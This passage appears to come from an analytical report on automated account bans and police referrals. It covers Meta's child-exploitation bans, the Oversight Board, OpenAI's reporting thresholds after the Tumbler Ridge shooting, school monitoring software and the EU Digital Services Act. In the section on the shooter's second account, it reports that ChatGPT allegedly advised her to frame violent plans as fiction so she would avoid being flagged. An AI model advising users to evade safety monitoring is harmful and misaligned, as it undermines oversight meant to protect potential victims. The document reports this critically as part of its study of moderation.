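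| User | What the user was told | State of the account when reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Aberdeen | Appeal refused | Restored within hours of journalists raising the case, a month after the ban | Arise TV |
| High-school student in Maryland | No further review possible, and her data would be deleted | Still closed | CBS News |
| Woman in Maryland with an account about her dogs | No warning before the ban | Restored after a television station asked | CBS News |
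| Private tutor and college student in Maryland | No clear reason | Both restored after a television station asked | WMAR-2 News |
| Great-grandmother in Massachusetts | Nothing about which item was at fault | Still closed days after Meta telephoned her | Boston 25 |
| Restaurant owner in Massachusetts | Prompts to follow to recover the account | Restored within a few days | Boston 25 |

The restaurant owner's case shows that Meta's ordinary process can work. The Aberdeen case is more troubling. Meta refused the man's appeal, then reversed its decision within hours and apologised for the mistake, though the only reported change was that journalists had asked about the case. Perhaps nobody had examined the first appeal properly. Meta may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, although it would have been very risky to restore an account that it still believed belonged to a child abuser.

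Meta said little about the wave as a whole. In July 2025 it declined to comment to the BBC, according to The Announcer GH's repost of the BBC report. A spokesperson later told CBS News Philadelphia they would look into a list of affected accounts, but did not answer the station's questions about the allegations or the appeals. Meta referred Boston 25 to a post claiming that advances in AI had helped it avoid disabling accounts by mistake "better than ever before". Even if that is true, a lower error rate can still produce more mistaken bans if a company bans more people.

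Meta may well have been banning more people. BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame* reports that Meta's Korean office told a member of the country's National Assembly that the company was cracking down globally on child sexual content. A crackdown can multiply false alarms without any software fault, so the many users who blamed a malfunctioning AI may have been wrong.

Meta explained a different kind of mistake much more fully in October 2026, after it had removed accounts linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone apologised and wrote that a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour had triggered the action. His post thus identified the signal, at least in outline, and admitted that the automated action was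 wrong. The people accused of child exploitation mostly wanted to know which item Meta had objected to, and Meta could tell them that without understanding an image classifier's score, even though such a score may be harder to trace than a spike in reading.

### Tips that investigators could not use

A false alarm about child abuse can also take up investigators' time. Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to NCMEC, and more than half of the 20.5 million reports NCMEC received in 2024 came from Meta, according to CBS News. The IT analyst in New Jersey wondered whether he was now on a list and whether the FBI would come to his door. It is unclear from the notices quoted in these news stories whether Meta had reported the user.

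Investigators who receive Meta's tips testified in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against the company for allegedly failing to protect underage users. Meta denied the allegation. The trial ran from 9 February to 25 March 2026, according to Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026). One agent testified that Meta's tips to his department had doubled from 2024 to 2025, but that many lacked crucial images, video or text, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* reports testimony that most alerts from Meta's platforms lacked such material.

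An unusable tip may still be accurate, because someone may have sent an illegal picture even if the report reached the police without it. The testimony does not show how many people Meta wrongly accused. But a report with no picture or text gives an investigator almost no way to clear an innocent person, and reading it takes time away from other children's cases.

Brian Levine, who directs a university cybersecurity institute, also told the jury as an expert witness that Meta had persistently failed to act against predators it knew about on its platforms, according to MLex. His evidence is compatible with the investigators' because a monitor can flag many innocent people and still miss many abusers. Sending more reports does not necessarily protect more children.

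### The Oversight Board's decision

Meta funds the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews some of Meta's content decisions. Users have complained to the Board about lost accounts since it began taking cases in 2020, but its charter does not let it hear those complaints as appeals. On 4 June 2026, the Board published its first decision on a permanent ban, in a case Meta had referred to it.

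The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes Meta's closure of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, a case that did not concern child exploitation. Two of the account's posts placed a bullseye over a journalist's face, a third attacked her with a sexual slur, and two more broke other rules. Meta had restricted the account ten times over the previous year, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live.

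The Board upheld the ban. It found that the two threats were credible and that permanent closure was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. The account's long record supported this conclusion, because warnings had not changed the user's behaviour.

In much of the rest of the decision, the Board criticises how Meta reached the result. Meta reviewed the threats and closed the dangerous account only after the journalist had complained to employees she happened to know. The man in Aberdeen similarly needed journalists' help to get his wrongly closed account reopened.

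The Board distinguishes two routes to a permanent ban. Most violations earn strikes, which expire after a year, and an account that collects enough of them is closed. For violations Meta considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, a single violation is enough, which the Board calls the "one and done" approach. Users accused of child exploitation may therefore get no earlier warning, and a single automated error can do much more harm.

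Users would find it hard to learn this from Meta's own pages. One page says a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another says ten. For egregious violations, staff consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board found so broad that different reviewers could reach different results on the same facts. The Board also objected that Meta had no option between the ordinary strikes system and a permanent ban for such cases, and suggested long temporary suspensions where there are mitigating factors.

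More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many of them said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything like it. Others blamed strangers who had taken over their accounts, or said that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. The Board called these accounts anecdotal but took them seriously enough to set out principles for Meta and other platforms. On reasons and appeals, it asks companies to:

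- notify users promptly, in a language they understand, of the rule they broke, the penalty and how to appeal;
- explain what part automation played in the review and in the penalty, and whether a government had asked for either;
- give users a dashboard with their past violations and pending appeals, or some other way to see the reasons for a ban after losing the account;
- let users explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.

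The Board adds that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. The user's written explanation could supply the new evidence a second check needs, if the user knows what to explain.

The principles are weakest on this last point because the Board does not expressly require companies to identify the offending post, message or like. The nurse in California already knew the rule and the penalty. If Meta had also told her that an automated system made the decision, its notice would have covered most of the Board's first two points, but she still would not have known which item to defend. The dashboard of past violations might show her which one it was.

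The Board's proposals for public reporting have a similar gap. The Board asks Meta to publish the number of accounts closed under each "one and done" rule and the number referred to the police, broken down by region and language. These figures would not show how many child-exploitation bans were wrong, because the Board does not ask for the number of successful appeals or an audit of a random sample.

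### What has changed since

In January 2026, Meta promised to carry out the Board's decision (*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Since the Board upheld the ban, Meta had nothing to reverse. WMAR-2 News reported in June that Meta had not formally responded to the Board's recommendations and had 60 days to do so. But the Board states that its decision contains no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so the deadline probably did not apply.

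Meta has changed its recovery process, telling users that an updated, AI-powered system would make appeals faster and more consistent across Facebook and Instagram. Meta had refused the Chicago teacher's appeal within minutes, so slowness was not his problem. An AI system could still help people like him if it read their explanations and compared them with the flagged item. Board member Suzanne Nossel saw "real positive potential" in using AI to resolve cases, according to WRTV's *Meta's Oversight Board raises 'transparency' concerns over disabled accounts*, but she insisted that Meta would have to train it carefully and audit its performance.

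The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts. It announced one such case on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had closed an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer had judged the picture. Meta again referred the case itself, and the account's owner had not appealed. The Board may use the case to improve the rules for everyone, but neither of its first two account cases tests an automated accusation of child exploitation against someone who denies it.

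### Acting on weak evidence when the harm is grave

Defenders of strict enforcement can point out that leaving a real abuser's account open may expose a child to serious harm. A wrongly banned user loses photographs, contacts and perhaps income, which is usually less serious. If so, the operator should act even on fairly weak evidence.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right, *B* the harm that a ban prevents if it is right, and *C* the harm that the ban does if it is wrong. Banning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

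*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 99 times as large as *C*, a 1% chance that the flag is right is enough to justify a ban. The monitor in the earlier worked example had a precision of 15%, so its flags would easily meet that threshold, even though most of the people banned would be innocent.

But a more serious offence also increases *C*. An accusation of child exploitation is far more frightening than one of spam, and it can harm a teacher or a nurse more than losing the account does. If the accusation makes a wrongful ban ten times as harmful, the required probability rises from 1% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure either harm precisely. They illustrate only that a grave offence lowers the required evidence less than it first appears to.

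The formula also treats a ban as a single step, but an operator can separately remove the picture, suspend the account, report it, close it permanently and delete its contents. Suspension may stop most of the immediate harm, so the danger to children is a good reason to suspend quickly. It is a much weaker reason to delete everything or refuse to review the decision, because these steps protect children only if they prevent harm that the suspension does not.

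Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to abusers. Human reviewers then clear 90% of the 800 innocent users but also 5% of the abusers. Compared with permanently banning all 1,000 accounts, the review restores the accounts of 720 innocent people and ten abusers. Someone could reasonably reject that trade-off, since one abuser may harm several children. It would be much harder to reject if better reviewers reinstated only one abuser. The case for permanent bans without a proper appeal therefore depends largely on how often reviewers would reinstate abusers, which Meta could measure.

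Explaining the accusation is less risky than lifting the ban, because the account can stay closed. But an abuser who learns which picture the monitor flagged may delete other copies or alter the next one. Giving only the date and type of activity would reveal less, and would often be enough to explain the accusation to someone whose account a stranger had used.

The wording of the notice also affects how much harm a false alarm does. If Meta names the rule, as the Board asks, it will tell some innocent people that they have sexually exploited a child. A vaguer notice would hurt them less but give them no specific accusation to answer. Meta could avoid much of this problem by describing its evidence accurately. If software has found that a picture resembles abuse material and no person has looked at it yet, Meta can say so in the notice, and the user will know that Meta suspects a violation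 but has not confirmed one.

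## When a flagged chat is reported to the police

US federal law requires companies to report the child-abuse material they find. For threats of violence, OpenAI sets its own threshold for contacting the police, and it has loosened that threshold since first describing it in August 2025. A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to someone's home, which a later appeal to OpenAI can't undo.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

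OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the original process. When the company detected users who were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the users' accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

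In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI described an extra stage between the first human review and a report to the police. When a case suggests serious harm, staff investigate it more thoroughly. They assess the risk using "structured criteria" and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. A case can meet the criteria even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date.

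A classifier selects which chats staff read, but people decide whether to report the user. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on the legal team make that decision, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. OpenAI may be unable to explain why a message scored high, but its reviewers should be able to say which criteria they thought the conversation met.

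A chat gives reviewers more information than a web search does. Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, said in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that a search for "how to bomb" is "extremely cryptic", whereas a conversation contains much more content. He also listed common false positives, including people writing fiction, people engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to test the chatbot. The extra detail does not always help reviewers recognize these cases, because a thriller writer may well specify the building, the rifle and the day of the attack.

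### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

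OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. OpenAI's leaders were trying to avoid a false alarm, but in this case they misjudged the danger.

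The monitor had worked, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed the outcome. The obstacle was the referral rule, which required an imminent threat. The leaders may have applied it correctly, since an attack eight months away was perhaps not imminent in June, but such a rule will miss dangerous people who are not about to act.

The public still does not know exactly what the reviewers read. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the account for discussing an attack on a "famous real-world mall". If so, the user had named a target, though not the one she later attacked.

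The local police had information that OpenAI lacked. The Journal reports that officers had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A referral would have let them read the chats alongside that history. This is a good reason to report some cases that look doubtful from the chats alone. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police already knew her and she still had access to a gun. British Columbia claims in a lawsuit that a referral would have prevented it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

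She had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her. According to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), the FBI told Canadian investigators about both accounts on 15 February. Mother Jones reported that on the second account, ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. If that is true, reviewers have reason to be suspicious of users who say they are writing a story, and honest novelists who are flagged will find it harder to clear themselves.

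### How the rules changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. The company had made its criteria "more flexible", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. This revision apparently began before the shooting, since O'Leary, writing on 26 February, dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

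OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. The Next Web (2026) noted that the company's changes were voluntary and it could reverse them at any time.

Canadian authorities have mostly pressured OpenAI rather than set rules. The federal AI minister summoned the company's officials and demanded clearer ways to escalate credible threats. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that Parliament has never established what AI companies must do when their systems detect possible danger. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code but had not received a response. The AI minister's office said that OpenAI was now in direct contact with the federal police's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but that it would be "premature" to call these measures sufficient.

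Even a regulator has had trouble getting an explanation from OpenAI. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for its policies and for details of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its software, then opened an investigation and ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

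### How a lower threshold adds innocent people

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts over three months, and 50 of them belong to people who would attack someone if nobody intervened. The table compares three possible rules for reporting a user. All the numbers are invented.

| OpenAI reports a user who shows | Dangerous people reported | Harmless people reported | Harmless people per dangerous one |
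|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a means and a time | 15 of 50 | about 50 of 9,950 (0.5%) | 3 |
| Signs of imminent risk, with or without those details | 30 of 50 | about 300 (3%) | 10 |
| Any sign of possible violence | 45 of 50 | about 1,490 (15%) | 33 |

The averages in the last column understate how many harmless people are reported for each extra dangerous person a looser rule catches. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one catches 15 more dangerous people and reports about 250 more harmless ones, or 17 for each extra dangerous person caught. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest catches another 15 but reports about 1,190 more harmless people, or 80 for each.

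Seventeen needless police visits may be acceptable to stop one mass shooting, especially if two officers just knock on the door and ask some questions. The visits are much harder to accept if the police break down the door or arrest people before asking questions. OpenAI sets the threshold but doesn't control how the police respond, so it cannot be sure how much harm each false alarm will do.

OpenAI's decision that it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account doesn't show whether the new threshold is good, because any rule can be loosened until it covers a case whose outcome is known. To judge the threshold, OpenAI would also need to count the similar-looking accounts from 2025 whose owners harmed nobody. Its review of past cases could supply part of that count, though OpenAI would not always know what a banned user did next.

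In a post on 30 October, OpenAI said it made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It gave no breakdown of the referrals and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline. If nine in ten referrals concerned someone dangerous, about 20 were false alarms, but if only one in ten did, more than 180 were.

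OpenAI's older statistics do not help because they count requests from governments, not OpenAI's own reports to the police. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 for the first half of 2026. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The most useful figure it could include would be the number of referrals in which the police found no danger, if the police are willing to share it with OpenAI.

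Missed threats put more pressure on companies to change their threshold for reporting chats than false alarms do. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced lawsuits from the province and from victims' families, and its chief executive had to apologise. Another lawsuit concerns a man whose account OpenAI suspended after a flag for "mass casualty weapons" and restored after human review. He was later charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. These are the plaintiff's allegations, but a reviewer who reads about them has reason to be stricter with flagged chats. A needless police visit is unlikely to attract as much attention.

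Some of OpenAI's newer measures do less harm when they are triggered by mistake. OpenAI said in the October post that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and that the company was working on ways to intervene earlier when a user seems fixated on violence. After a false alarm, a novelist might lose a useful answer but would not get a visit from the police.

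### What school monitoring shows

Schools have more experience with false alarms of this kind. Many American districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans pupils' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm and alerts staff. The Associated Press obtained figures from the district in Lawrence, Kansas, for an investigation published in August 2025. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there over ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them not to be problems. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

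These figures depend on which alerts school officials judged to be real concerns, and an alert they dismissed could still have involved a troubled pupil. The district also credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But roughly two false alarms for every real concern is tolerable only if the usual response is a conversation with a staff member.

A flagged chat sometimes leads to an arrest. The Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her by calling her Mexican. She answered in a chat on her school account with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

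This false alarm is easy to explain. The software correctly detected violent words, and the adults treated them as a plan. The staff could have seen what she was replying to by reading the earlier messages, without understanding how the detector worked.

The software also picks up what pupils type to chatbots. In autumn 2025, the Florida television station WFLA reported that a 13-year-old had asked ChatGPT on a school device how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, alerted the school's police officer. The boy said he was only "trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, but the police arrested him. OpenAI's stricter criteria for contacting the police did not apply because the alert came from Gaggle.

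Current and former pupils in Lawrence sued their district in federal court in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring was unconstitutional. Before the lawsuit, Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity in photographs from an art class and deleted them from the pupils' school accounts, which made the alert hard to contest. Some pupils could prove the mistake only because they had kept copies on their own devices.

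### Whether any referral has proved mistaken

There is no publicly documented case of an AI company reporting a user's chats about violence to the police and turning out to be wrong. Police investigated and cleared the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, but that case began with pictures rather than a threat in a chat.

At least one referral seems to have been right. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. He recorded places she often visited and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, which his lawyer said was untrue. A referral can therefore be justified even when part of what the user wrote is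 invented.

Another Florida case is harder to classify. A 30-year-old woman who was using Claude as a diary allegedly wrote in September that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's", and a few hours later wrote that she had bought a new gun. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* reports that, according to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged the chat, staff reviewed it, and the company contacted the police. Deputies detained her without incident, and she faces a charge of making a written threat. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

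If she was only venting, the referral was a false alarm about an attack. It may still have been reasonable, because the reviewers had read about a target and a new gun and could not ask her what she meant. She could also be guilty of making a threat she never planned to carry out, so even a conviction would not show whether she was dangerous.

In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a post on his own blog, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts this as one of two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for either. Anthropic says it may disclose user data in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury, but this gives users little idea of which chats qualify.

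The lack of documented mistakes is weak evidence that mistakes are rare. People the police visit and then clear have good reasons to keep quiet, and some may never learn that a chatbot company reported them. Successful referrals are more visible because they lead to arrests and court records. With more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, it would be surprising if every one concerned a real danger.

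### What someone can learn after a police visit

Suppose a novelist discusses a school shooting with ChatGPT in realistic detail, and OpenAI reports him to the police. Two officers visit him, read his manuscript and leave satisfied. The company and the police each have part of the information needed to explain the false alarm.

| What he wants to know | Who can tell him | What could justify a delay |
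|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI report me? | OpenAI or the police | He might hurt someone, flee or destroy evidence |
| Which messages caused the report? | OpenAI, or the police if they received them | The police have not yet questioned him about them |
| Why did the messages seem dangerous? | OpenAI's reviewers | The explanation could help him hide a real plan |
| What did the police conclude? | The police | The investigation is still open |
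| Is my account restricted? | OpenAI | Only the risk of alerting him before the police arrive |

The case for telling him nothing before the visit is strong, because a warning could lead him to bring forward any attack he was planning. Once the officers are at his door, he knows that someone has reported him, so hiding the source protects much less. Showing him the messages then also lets him say that they come from chapter nine.

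When the police close the case without finding any danger, most of the reasons to delay an explanation no longer apply. The police may still have to protect a witness or a related investigation. OpenAI might also keep its exact criteria private, because a real attacker could use them to avoid being reported. But it could still tell the novelist that reviewers had mistaken a scene in his book for a plan.

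OpenAI makes no clear promise to tell users when it reports their chats to the police. In its policy on police requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids it. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could be dangerous. As worded, the promise covers government demands, not reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. The novelist might therefore hear from OpenAI if a detective demanded his chats, but not if OpenAI sent them without being asked.

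A user can appeal if OpenAI closes his account, but the company describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. The police may keep a record of the report even after OpenAI restores the account. If OpenAI decides on appeal that the user was writing fiction, it should also send that finding to the police, so that any officer who later looks him up sees it alongside the original accusation.

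## The Digital Services Act and the duty to state reasons

If OpenAI had also closed the novelist's account and he lived in the European Union, the company would probably have had to tell him why. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they restrict a user because they consider that content illegal or against their terms. The duty covers closed accounts as well as removed or hidden posts. It does not cover reports to the police, so the company's explanation might not tell him who sent the officers.

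### Which parts of an AI service the Act covers

A user's rights depend on what the service does with her content. A hosting service stores content at its users' request and must give them a statement of reasons under Article 17. An online platform also spreads that content to the public, so it must also run a complaint system (Article 20) and deal with outside dispute bodies (Article 21). Search engines are a separate category. Lawmakers settled these definitions before ChatGPT launched, and a chatbot can fit more than one of them.

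| Part of an AI service | Likely category | Statement of reasons | Complaint system and dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public store of custom chatbots, public forum | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Private chats and files saved for the user | Hosting service | Probably | No |
| Web search | Online search engine | Not on that ground alone | No |

This is one plausible reading of the definitions, and the row on private chats is the least certain. ChatGPT and Claude save conversations and uploaded files for users to reopen, which is storage at the user's request, but an operator could argue that a chatbot generates text and does not host anything. If these services count as hosting services, people banned over private prompts have a right to reasons but not to the Act's complaint procedure.

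The companies' reports under the Act do not settle the question. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic reports only on the aspects of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and its overview does not list them. Someone banned over a private conversation with Claude therefore cannot tell from the overview whether Anthropic thinks the Act protects her.

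The duty to state reasons under Article 17 applies when the operator objects to something the user provided, such as a prompt or a picture. A ban for a suspicious login or an unsupported location concerns the account, so it may fall outside the duty. Google could perhaps have made that argument about Noah Dunnagan's account even if he had lived in the EU.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

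The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate these functions. They think it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, and they see a case for treating that function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

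From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce such risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties give banned users no new right to reasons or an appeal. They could still reveal false alarms, because OpenAI must assess effects on fundamental rights and auditors can examine many cases, while a user sees only their own.

### A vague notice, rewritten

Suppose the developer who asked an agent to try common passwords on her own staging site lives in Portugal, and the operator closes her account with a notice like Belo's: "Our automated systems detected a high volume of signals that violate our Usage Policy. We have revoked your access. You can appeal here."

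The middle column of the table rewrites that notice to meet Article 17, with invented details.

| What Article 17 requires | Rewritten notice | What the operator could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, its duration and where it applies | "We closed your account on 3 December 2026, permanently and in all countries." | Nothing |
| The facts relied on, and whether someone reported the content | "On 2 December at 14:10, you asked our agent to try a list of common passwords on a login form. Our own checks found this request. Nobody reported it." | The name of anyone who did report it, unless strictly necessary |
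| Any use of automation | "A classifier flagged the request. An employee then read the conversation and decided to close the account." | The score, the threshold and how the classifier works |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | "Rule C2 forbids trying to enter accounts without the owner's permission. Nothing in the conversation showed that you had permission." | Staff guidance on applying the rule |
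| How to contest the decision | "You can complain free of charge until 3 June 2027 and attach evidence. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court." | Nothing |

If the Act's complaint procedure does not cover private chats, the last row need only mention the remedies she has, such as going to court. If the operator considered her request illegal, it would also have to name the law and explain why the request broke it. That may seldom happen with chatbots, since OpenAI reported that all the moderation it did on its own initiative in 2024 was based on its terms.

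The right-hand column is based on what Article 17 leaves out. The article requires operators to disclose the use of automation, but it does not mention scores or thresholds. It also requires the information to be "as accurate and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances", and sufficient for the user to contest the decision. The operator therefore could not leave out facts it relied on, so if three earlier flags had counted against the developer, the notice would have to mention them.

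Article 17 does not explicitly require the operator to identify the offending message. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-liberties group, argued in a complaint against Facebook that the required facts include the specific content at issue. This is a complainant's argument, but it fits the purpose of the duty, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging a decision.

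The requirement in the fourth row is the hardest to meet for an operator that relies on a classifier alone. The operator has to explain why the request breaks the rule, rather than why it scored 0.93. An employee who has read the request can write that explanation without understanding the classifier. If nobody reads the request, the operator has only the score, or a rationale from another model that may have played no part in the decision.

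OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits the company to less than the Act requires. It says that after taking action, OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons". The page is written for users everywhere, so it does not show that OpenAI denies reasons to people in the EU, but it does not mention that they may have a right to them.

The exceptions are narrow and concern misleading commercial content and law enforcement, as Leerssen (2024) explains in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*. An operator can therefore withhold reasons from a bulk spammer, but it has no general right to withhold them just because they might help someone evade its detectors. Leerssen accepts that reasons could help criminals evade detection and that giving them at scale is costly, but he considers both worries mostly theoretical while so many platforms fail to explain their decisions at all.

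### A restriction that X did not explain

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child-abuse material. X's automated system wrongly flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation. X then removed his account from its search suggestions, left his posts out of search results and stopped showing them to people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about the restrictions, and he found out because other users could not find his account.

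Mekić wrote to X and received a standard reply that referred him to the Help Centre. X lifted the restriction within days but took far longer to explain it. Its lawyers did so only in January 2024, when they identified the post and conceded that it had broken no rule.

The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17. The standard reply contained none of the required information, and even the lawyers' letter did not describe the extent of the restriction or how to contest it. X objected that it could not be expected to send statements of reasons, given the number of posts on its service. The court answered that X had not substantiated this, and that its size did not excuse it because the law requires more transparency from large platforms.

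The court also held that the restriction itself broke X's contract with Mekić. X relied on terms that let it suspend paid features at any time and for any reason, but the court held these terms unfair to consumers. The court accepted that preventing the spread of child-abuse images justifies intervention, but Mekić had posted none, and that a detector had flagged him did not change this. On this reasoning, a company can be liable to a paying customer for a false alarm even if its detector worked as designed.

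The court awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days of his subscription, for the breach of contract and not for the missing explanation. It also refused to formally declare that X had violated Article 17, because he knew the reasons by then. An operator could conclude that it risks little by staying silent until someone sues. But the court did order X to provide a proper contact point for him, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000. NL Times reports that he also won an appeal in a separate case over access to his personal data.

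Users can sue only over restrictions they notice. Leerssen points out that anyone can test whether an account has vanished from search, but proving that a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people is much harder. The Codex users whom OpenAI silently rerouted to a weaker model had a similar problem. It is unclear whether such rerouting counts as a "partial suspension" of a service, which would require a statement of reasons.

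### Complaining to the company and to an outside body

A platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after telling them of a decision. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. Software could still sort the complaints or draft replies. The Act sets no minimum time for a human review, so an employee who approves a hundred drafts an hour might satisfy the wording while adding little to the software's assessment.

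OpenAI's 2024 report states that a human agent reviews appeals against closed accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the one-minute rejection that a user described in November.

Users must also be able to contact the company in a way that is not fully automated. The Amsterdam court held that listing an email address was not enough. OpenAI designates an AI chat as its contact point for EU users and also gives an American toll-free number, which would be a real alternative only if a person answers it.

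*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook did not let users challenge decisions effectively. RTÉ reported that the appeal forms did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. This may help explain why Meta rejected some appeals within minutes.

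On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced that changes offered by Meta had become legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. It will let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission closed this part of its investigation, while other parts continue.

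The text box will help people who know what Meta objected to, but the reported commitments do not include more specific ban notices.

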